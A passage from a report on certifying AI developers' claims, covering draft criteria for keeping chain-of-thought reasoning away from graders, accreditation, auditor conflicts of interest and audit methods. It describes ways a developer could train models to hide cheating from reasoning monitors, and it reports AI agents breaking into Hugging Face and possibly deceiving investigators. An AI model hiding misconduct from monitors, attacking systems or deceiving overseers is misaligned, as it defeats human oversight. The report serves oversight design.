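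Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* sets out the criteria. All of the training data must fall into one of four categories:

- data that a party with the necessary rights provided for training, under a contract
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain worldwide
- data that the developer fully owns

Fairly Trained does not certify any model that relies on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Its criteria also apply to outside models that the developer builds on and to models that generate synthetic training data. Otherwise, a developer could use a model trained on unlicensed music to generate imitation songs, train a new model on them and truthfully say that the new model was not trained on any copyrighted recordings.

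The data rule is easy to apply because a certifier can check which category each dataset belongs to. The other requirements are less precise. The developer needs a "robust" process for checking its suppliers' rights and another for keeping records of the data behind each model, but "robust" is vague in much the same way as OpenAI's "rigorous".

An applicant to Fairly Trained fills out a short form, then sends a written submission and pays a fee. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. If it approves, the applicant pays an annual fee, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certification every year. The first year costs $650 for a company with revenue under $100,000 and $6,500 for one with revenue over $10 million. If a reviewer's time cost $200 an hour, $6,500 would pay for about 32 hours, with nothing left to run the organisation. That might be enough time to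 read contracts and follow up on odd answers, but nobody could go through a large company's training code in 32 hours.

In an early 2024 interview with Scientific American, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex said that Fairly Trained mainly asks companies what data they train on and what internal processes ensure that employees use only that data. He called much of the scheme "trust-based" and added, "We don't come in and dive into your systems". He thought this was adequate for the time being because companies that train on unlicensed work were pretty open about it.

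This was a reasonable defence when companies were publicly arguing that scraping was fair use. It has weakened as licensing has become a selling point, because a company that scrapes now has more reason to keep quiet about it. MusicRadar's *Guilt-free AI?* reports that Suno, a music generator whose makers had admitted training early models on scraped recordings, has introduced models trained on licensed data, and that the industry's press releases are now full of talk about ethics.

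The certifier takes several things on trust, most importantly that the developer trained the model on the data it described. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that even proof that a dataset is clean would not be enough, because the developer may have trained on a different one. Fairly Trained also accepts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent, without requiring each artist's agreement. After certification, it relies on developers to report changes in their practices. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* says the organisation will rescind a certificate if the new practices would not qualify, and may withdraw one without a refund if new information comes to light.

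BMAT, a music-technology company, checks the training files themselves. Its *Decoding voice cloning and recognition* (2024) describes a process in which a developer submits its training audio and BMAT compares it with a database of 180 million audio fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of recordings. This can catch a famous song included by accident. BMAT overstates the result when it writes that the analysis guarantees that only copyright-free content was used in training. A developer could leave out copyrighted files, and an obscure recording may not be in the database. A match doesn't prove infringement either, since the developer may hold a licence. Combining BMAT's scan with Fairly Trained's review of licences would be stronger than either alone, but someone would still have to show that the finished weights were trained on the submitted files.

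The scheme is small. It launched with nine companies, and an undated list from Fairly Trained names 13 holders, 12 of them in music or audio. The exception is KL3M, a family of language models. Newton-Rex had said in the interview that he knew of no large language model that could qualify. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* came later. So at least one language model developer was able to meet a strict rule about data.

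Companies can also have one model within a larger product certified. They receive a different badge and must tell users which parts are certified and which are not. The music platform Jen did this for its audio models, and Kits AI did it for its voice and instrument models. A developer that used claim A for one model in a product with several would need to make the same disclosure.

### When the developer writes the criteria

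Fairly Trained wrote the criteria for its certificate, and applicants cannot change them. Large AI developers, by contrast, often make their most detailed safety commitments in their own safety frameworks, which some laws now require them to publish. An auditor can check whether a company kept its commitments, but passing the audit doesn't show that the commitments were adequate.

Suppose one developer promises to test for hazardous capabilities "before major releases, where appropriate". It makes four releases in a year, decides that none is major, and tests nothing. Its auditor reports full compliance. A rival promises a test every two weeks and misses one out of 26, so its auditor reports a failure. A buyer who compares the two reports will prefer the company that did no testing, which gives the rival a reason to make a vaguer promise next year.

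The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, found a related problem in early drafts of standards for managing AI. Some drafts deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" development open, while others defined it in detail but not necessarily in line with what governments or the public wanted. The group warned that if standards leave too much to each company, certifiers won't know what to look for and purchasers won't be able to compare certificates. Ausrine Skarnulyte, who runs the voice-cloning company Voice-Swap, made the same complaint about "ethical AI" in music when she told MusicRadar that if every company defines ethics for itself, "the label itself stops being informative".

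A good reply is that training methods change faster than standards committees meet, and the developer's engineers usually know about a new risk before anyone else does. A standard from 2022 would probably not have mentioned graders that read a chain of thought, because products that reason at length before answering only became common later. Fixed rules can also keep companies running an obsolete test because the certificate depends on it. Critics of the American organic label made a similar complaint.

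Criteria can change quickly without the developer changing them. Sensiba, an audit firm, says that AIUC updates its standard every quarter. A scheme owner could also let developers propose new kinds of evidence while keeping control of what counts as failure. If an engineer finds a better way to show that no grader received the chain of thought, the certifier should be free to accept it, but the developer should not get to decide that an exposure affecting 2 per cent of episodes is too small to matter. Each certificate would need to name the edition of the criteria it was based on, or companies could choose the most lenient one.

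### How to satisfy claim A and defeat its purpose

Claim A is meant to keep the chain of thought useful as evidence of what a model is doing. A looser version might read, "No reward model had access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning," where a reward model is a model that scores attempts. A developer could satisfy this version while training its model to hide misconduct.

One way is to filter attempts by their reasoning instead of scoring the reasoning. Suppose 1,000 attempts at a programming task pass the automatic checks, and 200 of them cheated. The chain of thought mentions the cheating in 150 of those 200 attempts. A program reads the reasoning and removes those 150, and the reward model then scores the remaining 850 without seeing any reasoning. The filter has raised the share of successful cheating that goes unmentioned in the reasoning from a quarter to all of it,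 so training can reinforce only unmentioned cheating.

A developer could get around the wording in other ways. A second model could summarise the reasoning and pass the summary to the reward model, or human raters could read the reasoning. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer could also fine-tune the model on examples that a classifier chose for their innocent-looking reasoning.

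The criteria therefore have to define their terms by effect. In the draft below, a "grader" is any person or program that scores training episodes, selects them or changes their weight in training. Including people makes the draft stricter than claim A, which mentions only automated graders. "Chain of thought" includes excerpts, summaries and scores derived from it.

| Element | Draft criterion for claim A |
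|---|---|
| Scope | Every reinforcement learning run that contributed to the named version's weights, including runs on the earlier models it descends from; the selection of reasoning examples for fine-tuning; any model that supplied those examples |
| Required evidence | Training code and settings for each run; a list of every program that received episode data; logs of what each program received; raw inputs from episodes that the certifier picks; the developer's incident reports |
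| Permitted exceptions | Monitors that read the chain of thought but cannot affect rewards or the choice of episodes; repairs to a faulty task after a monitor raises an alert, with a record of each repair; a disclosed limit on the length of reasoning |
| Failure | A grader received any chain of thought from an episode that affected the weights, or the developer cannot account for a run |

The rule about models that supply training examples follows Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data. Without it, a developer could train one model under a grader that punishes honest reasoning, then train a second model to imitate the first.

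The exception for repairs is hard to define. Engineers who learn from a monitor that a task rewards cheating ought to fix the task. But if they keep altering tasks and restarting the run until the reasoning looks clean, they are selecting for clean-looking reasoning by hand. A record of each repair at least lets the certifier see how often this happened. The length limit is also a compromise, because a model under pressure to be brief may leave out an admission.

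The failure condition has no minimum number of exposed episodes. In a run of 50 million episodes, an error that exposed one in a million would expose 50, and the developer would fail. That may seem harsh, and it gives developers a reason not to look too carefully for errors. A scheme could soften the rule by offering a different statement, in which the certifier reports how many episodes were exposed and when. A customer might reasonably accept 50, though the developer still could not advertise claim A.

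Criteria like these are easier to apply when they are split into small, separate questions. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) does this for the training-data summary that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose models. It assesses each field with weighted questions, such as whether the information is accurate and whether it is consistent with other documentation for the same model. Weights make sense for rating a document, but they would be a mistake for claim A, because good record-keeping could then make up for an exposed chain of thought.

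### Criteria for claim B

For claim B, the certifier first has to confirm that the developer tested the same checkpoint it released. It can do this by comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes.

| Element | Draft criterion for claim B |
|---|---|
| Scope | One hazard, one named edition of a test and the exact weights that the developer released |
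| Required evidence | Hashes of the tested and released files; a scoring rule that the certifier received before the first attempt; settings that show the filters were off; the model's output from every attempt, including abandoned ones |
| Permitted exceptions | A copy with extra training solely to remove refusals, if the developer supplies the training record and compares the copy's other abilities with the original's; removal of faulty questions by reviewers who have not seen the model's answers, with the score reported both ways; a repeat after a logged technical fault |
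| Failure | The tested and released weights differ outside the permitted exception; the developer changed the rule after testing began; an attempt is missing; or the model refused more than 2 per cent of the questions |

The 2 per cent limit is only illustrative, but the criteria need some limit to catch refusals trained into the weights.

The scoring rule also has to specify the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If one developer allowed one attempt and another allowed ten, both could report honestly on the same model and leave readers with opposite impressions.

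The failure row sets no condition on the score itself, so a model that answered every question about nerve agents correctly would satisfy claim B. But a customer who sees the mark may well think the model did not show the hazardous capability. The scheme owner should therefore require the developer to print the score and the alarm threshold next to the mark.

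## How certifiers are accredited, paid and kept independent

Even with precise criteria for claims A and B, relying parties would still depend on the certifier. Its staff may not know how to read the logs of a reinforcement learning system, or they may read them correctly and pass a large client anyway. Accreditation is meant to catch both problems, but it does less about the fact that the company being examined usually pays the certifier.

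### Who checks the certifier

Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States or SAC in Singapore, that assesses certifiers. A certifier applies to be accredited for particular kinds of certification, called its scope. Assessors read its procedures, check its staff's qualifications, review files from finished jobs and watch its auditors work at a client's site. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation. The accreditation body repeats its checks in later years and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

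Different standards apply at each level.

| Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1 |

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh's *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) says accreditation bodies can use the new standard as their criteria. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) says certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because AI management is a new certification market. The journalist Tom Quinn (2025) reports that the standard is meant to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. The worry about unchecked vendors is reasonable, but BSI also sells certification,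 so it stands to gain if customers become wary of unaccredited certifiers.

Accreditation for AI management systems shows that a certifier can audit how an organisation runs its AI work, but it would not cover claim A. ISO/IEC 17065 fits claim A better because it extends to processes, but an accreditation body would first need assessors who could tell whether a certifier had traced a grader's inputs correctly. Until then, a certifier could sell an unaccredited certificate for claim A while advertising its accreditation for something else, so relying parties should check what the accreditation covers.

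Accreditation in one country counts in another because accreditation bodies examine each other. British officials describe this principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Accreditation bodies belong to regional groups. According to IAAC, the group for the Americas, a regional group assesses its own members but needs global recognition for the results to count internationally. Since 1 January 2026 that recognition has come from Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which combines two older organisations, one mainly for certifiers and one mainly for laboratories. Its members sign an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations.

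For example, Singapore's SAC is a full member, so an American buyer can give the same weight to a certificate from a certifier accredited by SAC as to one from a certifier accredited by ANAB in the United States. NATA, which accredits Australian laboratories, says in *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026) that a single arrangement will cover the scopes of both older organisations. That would suit claim B, which might need a laboratory to run the test and a certifier to interpret the result.

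Accreditation bodies generally charge the certifiers they assess, so they can face the same conflict of interest as certifiers paid by the companies they certify. The conflict is probably less serious for accreditation bodies, because a certifier that dislikes its national body often cannot switch to another.

Nothing comparable exists yet for people who audit frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the insurer AIUC, all of which do or sell related work, although these staff did not sign on their employers' behalf.

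In September 2026 several large AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessment of their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring it, but readers can accept her description of the gap without accepting that remedy.

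### When the company under audit hires the auditor

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. An auditor that writes harsh reports may lose next year's contract to a more lenient rival, and clients soon learn which auditors are lenient. This gives auditors a reason to go easy on clients even when nobody offers a bribe.

Bond ratings are the usual warning about letting companies pay the certifiers that assess them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, draws the comparison in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, and there is some evidence that the fees influenced the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the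 Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charged those companies and an agency that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

That comparison could not show which agency was right. Measuring how often auditors report falsely requires knowing the truth independently of their reports, and Duflo and colleagues found a way to do this for pollution.

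### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants hire a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

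Many auditors evidently were not taking all the required samples. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, then around $480, for an audit, but taking all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

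- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

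The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran back-checks on a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, and 73% of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, compared with about 56% in the back-checks. By this measure, auditors falsely passed about 29% of the readings.

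Under the new system the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they passed fewer readings at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms volunteering for the experiment. But the improvement was incomplete. For particles, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

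Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system, with most of the improvement in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% where readings were less than 50% over it.

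The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Pay for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began in the second year. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much, since an auditor could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

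Back-checks could work for claim A because a second examiner can find the answer independently. Another team could draw training runs at random and inspect the raw grader inputs again. But a 20% rate would be too low for a certifier with few clients. In Gujarat, one team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each report had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team that falsified all 15 would have a 96% chance of facing at least one. An AI certifier that falsified reports for all three of its clients would have a 49% chance. A scheme with so few clients would need to recheck nearly everything.

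Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The study had 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than the organisations that could now examine a frontier training run. Understanding a company's training software takes an auditor much longer than sampling a smokestack. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial audit.

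### TRUSTe, a seal that attracted the wrong sites

The Gujarat plants had to commission audits. But when certification is voluntary, a lenient certifier may also attract applicants that need a reassuring mark because they behave badly, which economists call adverse selection. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, seems to have had this problem.

Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular ones. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave a new email address to each web form it found, then counted the messages that arrived. It also installed programs from each site on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with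 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

Edelman checked how the sites on TRUSTe's old membership lists behaved at the time of his study. None of the 28 sites on the January 1998 list was untrustworthy. By January 2006 the list had grown to 1,554 sites, including less popular ones, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. The early members gave the seal a good reputation that later applicants could benefit from. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

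SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified, which weakens the study. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundling advertising software with a download. A site could meet every requirement and still fail Edelman's measure, so the result partly reflects how little the seal required. The seal still misled visitors who took it as a sign of general good conduct.

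TRUSTe (2006) had disputed the conclusion after an early version of the study circulated. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It also charged applicants, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999, but it required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the study (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. A certifier can apparently charge applicants and still avoid TRUSTe's results if it examines those applicants closely. BBBOnLine's strictness led to a backlog, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to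 new applicants.

TRUSTe promised on its website that it recertified all certified sites each year. In a 2014 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also said that TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008 but had not required clients to stop describing it as a non-profit.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. A year's fees from 26 clients paying the top rate that Edelman lists would have covered it. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also bars the company from misrepresenting its certification process or who takes part. Each violation of the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000.

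### How much a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows what leniency costs the relying party. Suppose 1,000 developers apply for a certificate on claim A, and 700 of them comply with it. The certifier passes 95% of those, or 665, and wrongly rejects 35, perhaps because their records are poor. It also passes 20% of the 300 that don't comply, or 60. A buyer who sees a certificate should then have this much confidence that the developer complies:

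> P(complies, given a pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 92%

If the certifier instead passes 80% of the developers that don't comply, the result is much worse:

> (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 73%

Without certification, the buyer would have been 70% confident in any applicant, so the lenient certifier's certificate raises the buyer's confidence by less than four percentage points. But the lenient certifier issues 905 certificates and the strict one issues 725, so if they charge for each certificate, the lenient one earns about 25% more for a much less useful service. Fairly Trained has a mild version of this incentive, because only applicants it approves go on to pay its annual fee.

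Edelman shows that a certificate raises a rational buyer's confidence in an applicant only if trustworthy applicants receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. If the certifier passed 95% of both groups, a buyer who was 70% confident before seeing the certificate would still be 70% confident afterward.

TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate was a weak defence because an overall rate doesn't show whether a certifier turned away the right applicants. The strict certifier in the example rejects 27.5% of applicants and the lenient one 9.5%, but a certifier could also reject 12% at random.

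A lenient certifier's certificate is even weaker evidence of compliance if leniency changes who applies. Suppose 70% of all developers comply, but only half of those that go to the lenient certifier do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer with its certificate complies is 0.475 / 0.875, or about 54%. A buyer who knew nothing else about a developer should therefore trust it less after seeing the certificate. The TRUSTe seal appears to have worked this way.

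Nobody has measured these rates for AI certifiers. A scheme owner could measure them by mixing training records that contain a known exposure of the chain of thought with ordinary records, then counting how many certifiers find the exposure. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that analyses a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

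### How AI evaluators are funded in 2026

Donations fund some of the best-known outside bodies, including AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but does no audits itself. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. The full budget comes to about $464,000 per employee per year. Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers.

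Donors can have interests too. AVERI's include the insurer AIUC and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though none at executive level.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. It took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents.

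A version of the model the investigators used had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its answers were deliberately deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to read the records. If METR had bought the credits itself, the money would still have gone to OpenAI, and the investigators would still have depended on the same model. Using another company's model would have addressed that problem, but someone would have had to pay for it, and OpenAI would have had to let outside software read its records.

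Evaluators that refuse fees still depend on developers for access, and a developer can refuse to work with them again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind two new California laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio what she hears from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ..." Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

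### Who should pay

There is a good case for letting developers pay certifiers. Developers have the money, and fee income grows with the number of clients, so a certifier can hire staff when demand rises instead of waiting for a grant. Companies also normally pay for their own financial audits. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires the auditor directly.

A certifier with many clients also has a reputation to protect. In a companion study, the same four economists found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

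But financial audit relies on supervision as well as reputation. Since 2002 a non-profit overseer has decided who may audit US public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. US law also restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. The precedent supports letting companies pay their certifiers if the certifiers are supervised, but AI has no such supervisor yet. Frontier AI certifiers would also have very few potential clients. A certifier with four clients who pay equal amounts would lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it would have far more reason to fear losing a client than an accounting firm with hundreds.

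Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. No developer could then pay a particular evaluator more for a favorable report. But if developers still chose their evaluators, they could choose lenient ones, who would welcome the work even at a fixed fee. The Gujarat system avoided this by combining a common fund with random assignment. Either a scheme owner or a state could assign the evaluators. A state can compel a developer to accept an evaluator, but its choice may be open to political pressure.

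Insurers are another possible source of funding. An insurer has reason to want accurate audits, because it pays when a covered product causes harm. It has much less reason to care about claim A, since a grader could read a model's chain of thought for months without causing a customer any insurable loss.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
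| The developer pays directly | The developer | Funding grows with demand | The developer can shop for leniency |
| A common fund pays | A scheme owner or a state | A lenient report earns the certifier no extra business | There must be several competent certifiers to choose from |
| Donors pay | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | The certifier needs no fee from the developer | Money is short, and the developer still controls access |
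| An insurer pays | The insurer | False certificates can cost the insurer money | Some breaches never lead to a claim |

Where developers still pay auditors directly, other safeguards can reduce the pressure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop around. They also want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control. The letter also asked companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would mean that a developer could not suppress a finding by silencing only one group.

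For claim A, I expect the scheme owner to start with a common fund and a small number of accredited certifiers. Each developer would pay a published fee before the examination begins, and the certifier would receive the same amount whether the developer passed or failed. The fee would have to cover the full cost of reading the logs, since an auditor who is paid 24,000 rupees has little reason to do work worth 40,000.

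## How auditors check what happened in training

An auditor checking claim A would want other records from the training run as well as the logs. In each training episode, a program has to keep the model's chain of thought out of the grader's input by separating it from the answer. A small bug in that program can pass the chain of thought to the grader, which would make claim A false.

### The records of a run

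To learn which text can reach a grader, an auditor finds the function in the training code that builds the grader's input and traces where its text comes from. Code that looks correct can still fail. For example, a program might remove the model's reasoning by deleting everything between an opening marker and a closing marker. If the model hits its length limit before writing the closing marker, the program finds no complete block to delete and passes the reasoning to the grader. A careful reader might spot this, but a large company may have many graders written by different teams. The developer might also hand over a different version of the code from the one it ran. Version-control software helps by recording each change and its date, but an administrator can rewrite the history, and an engineer can start a run from a private copy.

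Configuration files hold the settings for one run, such as which graders it uses and whether each one receives the reasoning. They are short enough for an auditor to read all of them. But an engineer can override a setting when launching a run or change it when restarting after a crash. The file shows only the intended settings, so the auditor should compare it with the settings the software recorded at each start.

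Run logs record which graders the software called, when it called them and what scores they returned, so auditors can use them to find a grader that nobody listed. The logs may have innocent gaps, because companies delete old entries or store only some of them to save money. Auditors can find gaps through compute accounting, which compares the work in the logs with the computing power the company used. If the logs account for 9,000 hours on a cluster and the usage records show 10,000, the company must explain the other 1,000. Brundage and colleagues recommend this check but call it technically challenging, and they expect auditors to rely on the company's own figures in less intensive audits.

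Samples of training data matter because a developer can shape a model's reasoning through the examples it picks for fine-tuning. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders inspect those examples, then the reinforcement learning tasks and reward models, and finally the recorded episodes. To interpret the episodes, an auditor needs technical context, including whether the developer discards bad attempts or gives them low scores. Doing either because of an attempt's chain of thought would breach the draft criteria for claim A. The auditor should pick the episode numbers, since a developer could choose episodes that make its training look better than it was.

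The stored grader inputs are the most direct evidence for claim A. Sampling them works well if the error is common. Anthropic's error exposed about 8% of chains of thought, and a random sample of 50 episodes would catch an error of that size with probability 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. If the error exposed one episode in a million, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of catching it. The sampling method matters too. If an error affects 3 of 400 collections of tasks, an auditor who reads every episode in 20 randomly chosen collections would miss it 86% of the time.

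Software can search all the inputs instead. For each episode, it could check whether any twelve consecutive words of the chain of thought appear in the text that the grader received. Some matches would be harmless, because models often repeat a sentence of their reasoning in the answer. The search would also miss a summary of the reasoning, or a score derived from it, so people would still have to read a sample. If the developer kept the episodes but not the grader inputs, the auditor could run the code again to rebuild them, but the rebuilt inputs might differ from the originals if the code has changed since training.

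Checkpoints show the effects of training, but not what a grader received. An auditor might test a series of checkpoints and find that the model always cheats on 20% of hard tasks, but admits to cheating in its reasoning in 75% of those attempts at first and only 10% by the end. That would suggest pressure on the reasoning, but a limit on its length could have the same effect. Apollo Research wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints because a model's tendency to pursue goals covertly may be visible midway through training and hidden by the end. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. A developer could withhold an awkward checkpoint or might already have deleted it, so the auditor also needs a list of every checkpoint the software saved.

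Apollo also wants developers to keep a record of their decisions during training. Apollo argues that if engineers repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning with examples of nicer reasoning, the result becomes hard to distinguish from training on the chain of thought directly. Nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable. The record should be easier to share than training data because it reveals fewer secrets, but the developer writes it and has a reason to understate how often it intervened.

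Staff interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down. An engineer might remember a temporary grader that was never added to the official list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees also forget, guess and protect colleagues, and they may say less if their employer chooses who speaks. Ideally, an interview gives the auditor something to look up, such as a date or the name of a run.

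For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR used three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Documents that staff wrote before anyone planned a review are probably the hardest to tailor to an auditor.

Auditors can be most confident when records from different people and systems agree. To hide an exposed run, a developer would have to alter the settings, logs, stored inputs and usage records consistently, and nobody who worked on the run could mention it. An honest mistake is more likely to leave a mismatch between records. Cryptographic methods can make some of these records harder to alter later.

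### What a short visit can miss

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that covers areas including health and safety, child labour and working hours. A local company had carried out the inspection. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but locked exits and barred windows had trapped many of the workers.

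A factory manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again afterwards. Unannounced visits and private conversations with workers help inspectors discover this. Bars on windows stay in place during the inspection, so an inspector who passes a building with barred windows either hasn't looked properly or hasn't objected. Fixing that requires a more competent inspector, or one with less to lose by failing the factory.

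Both problems could arise with claim A. A developer could disconnect a forbidden grader for the week of the auditor's visit, or the auditor could miss one that is plainly listed in a configuration file. But unlike a factory inspector, who can't go back and check whether a door was locked last week, an auditor of AI training can examine a run months after it ended if the developer kept full records.

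### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that customers who read an audit report can tell how long the auditor worked and how much access the auditor had. For example, an auditor might have spent three weeks with the model or three years inside the company.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors assume about deception |
|---|---|---|---|
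| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote tests of several versions of a model, including its chain of thought; a little internal information; the company's own statements about training | They take the company's statements largely at face value |
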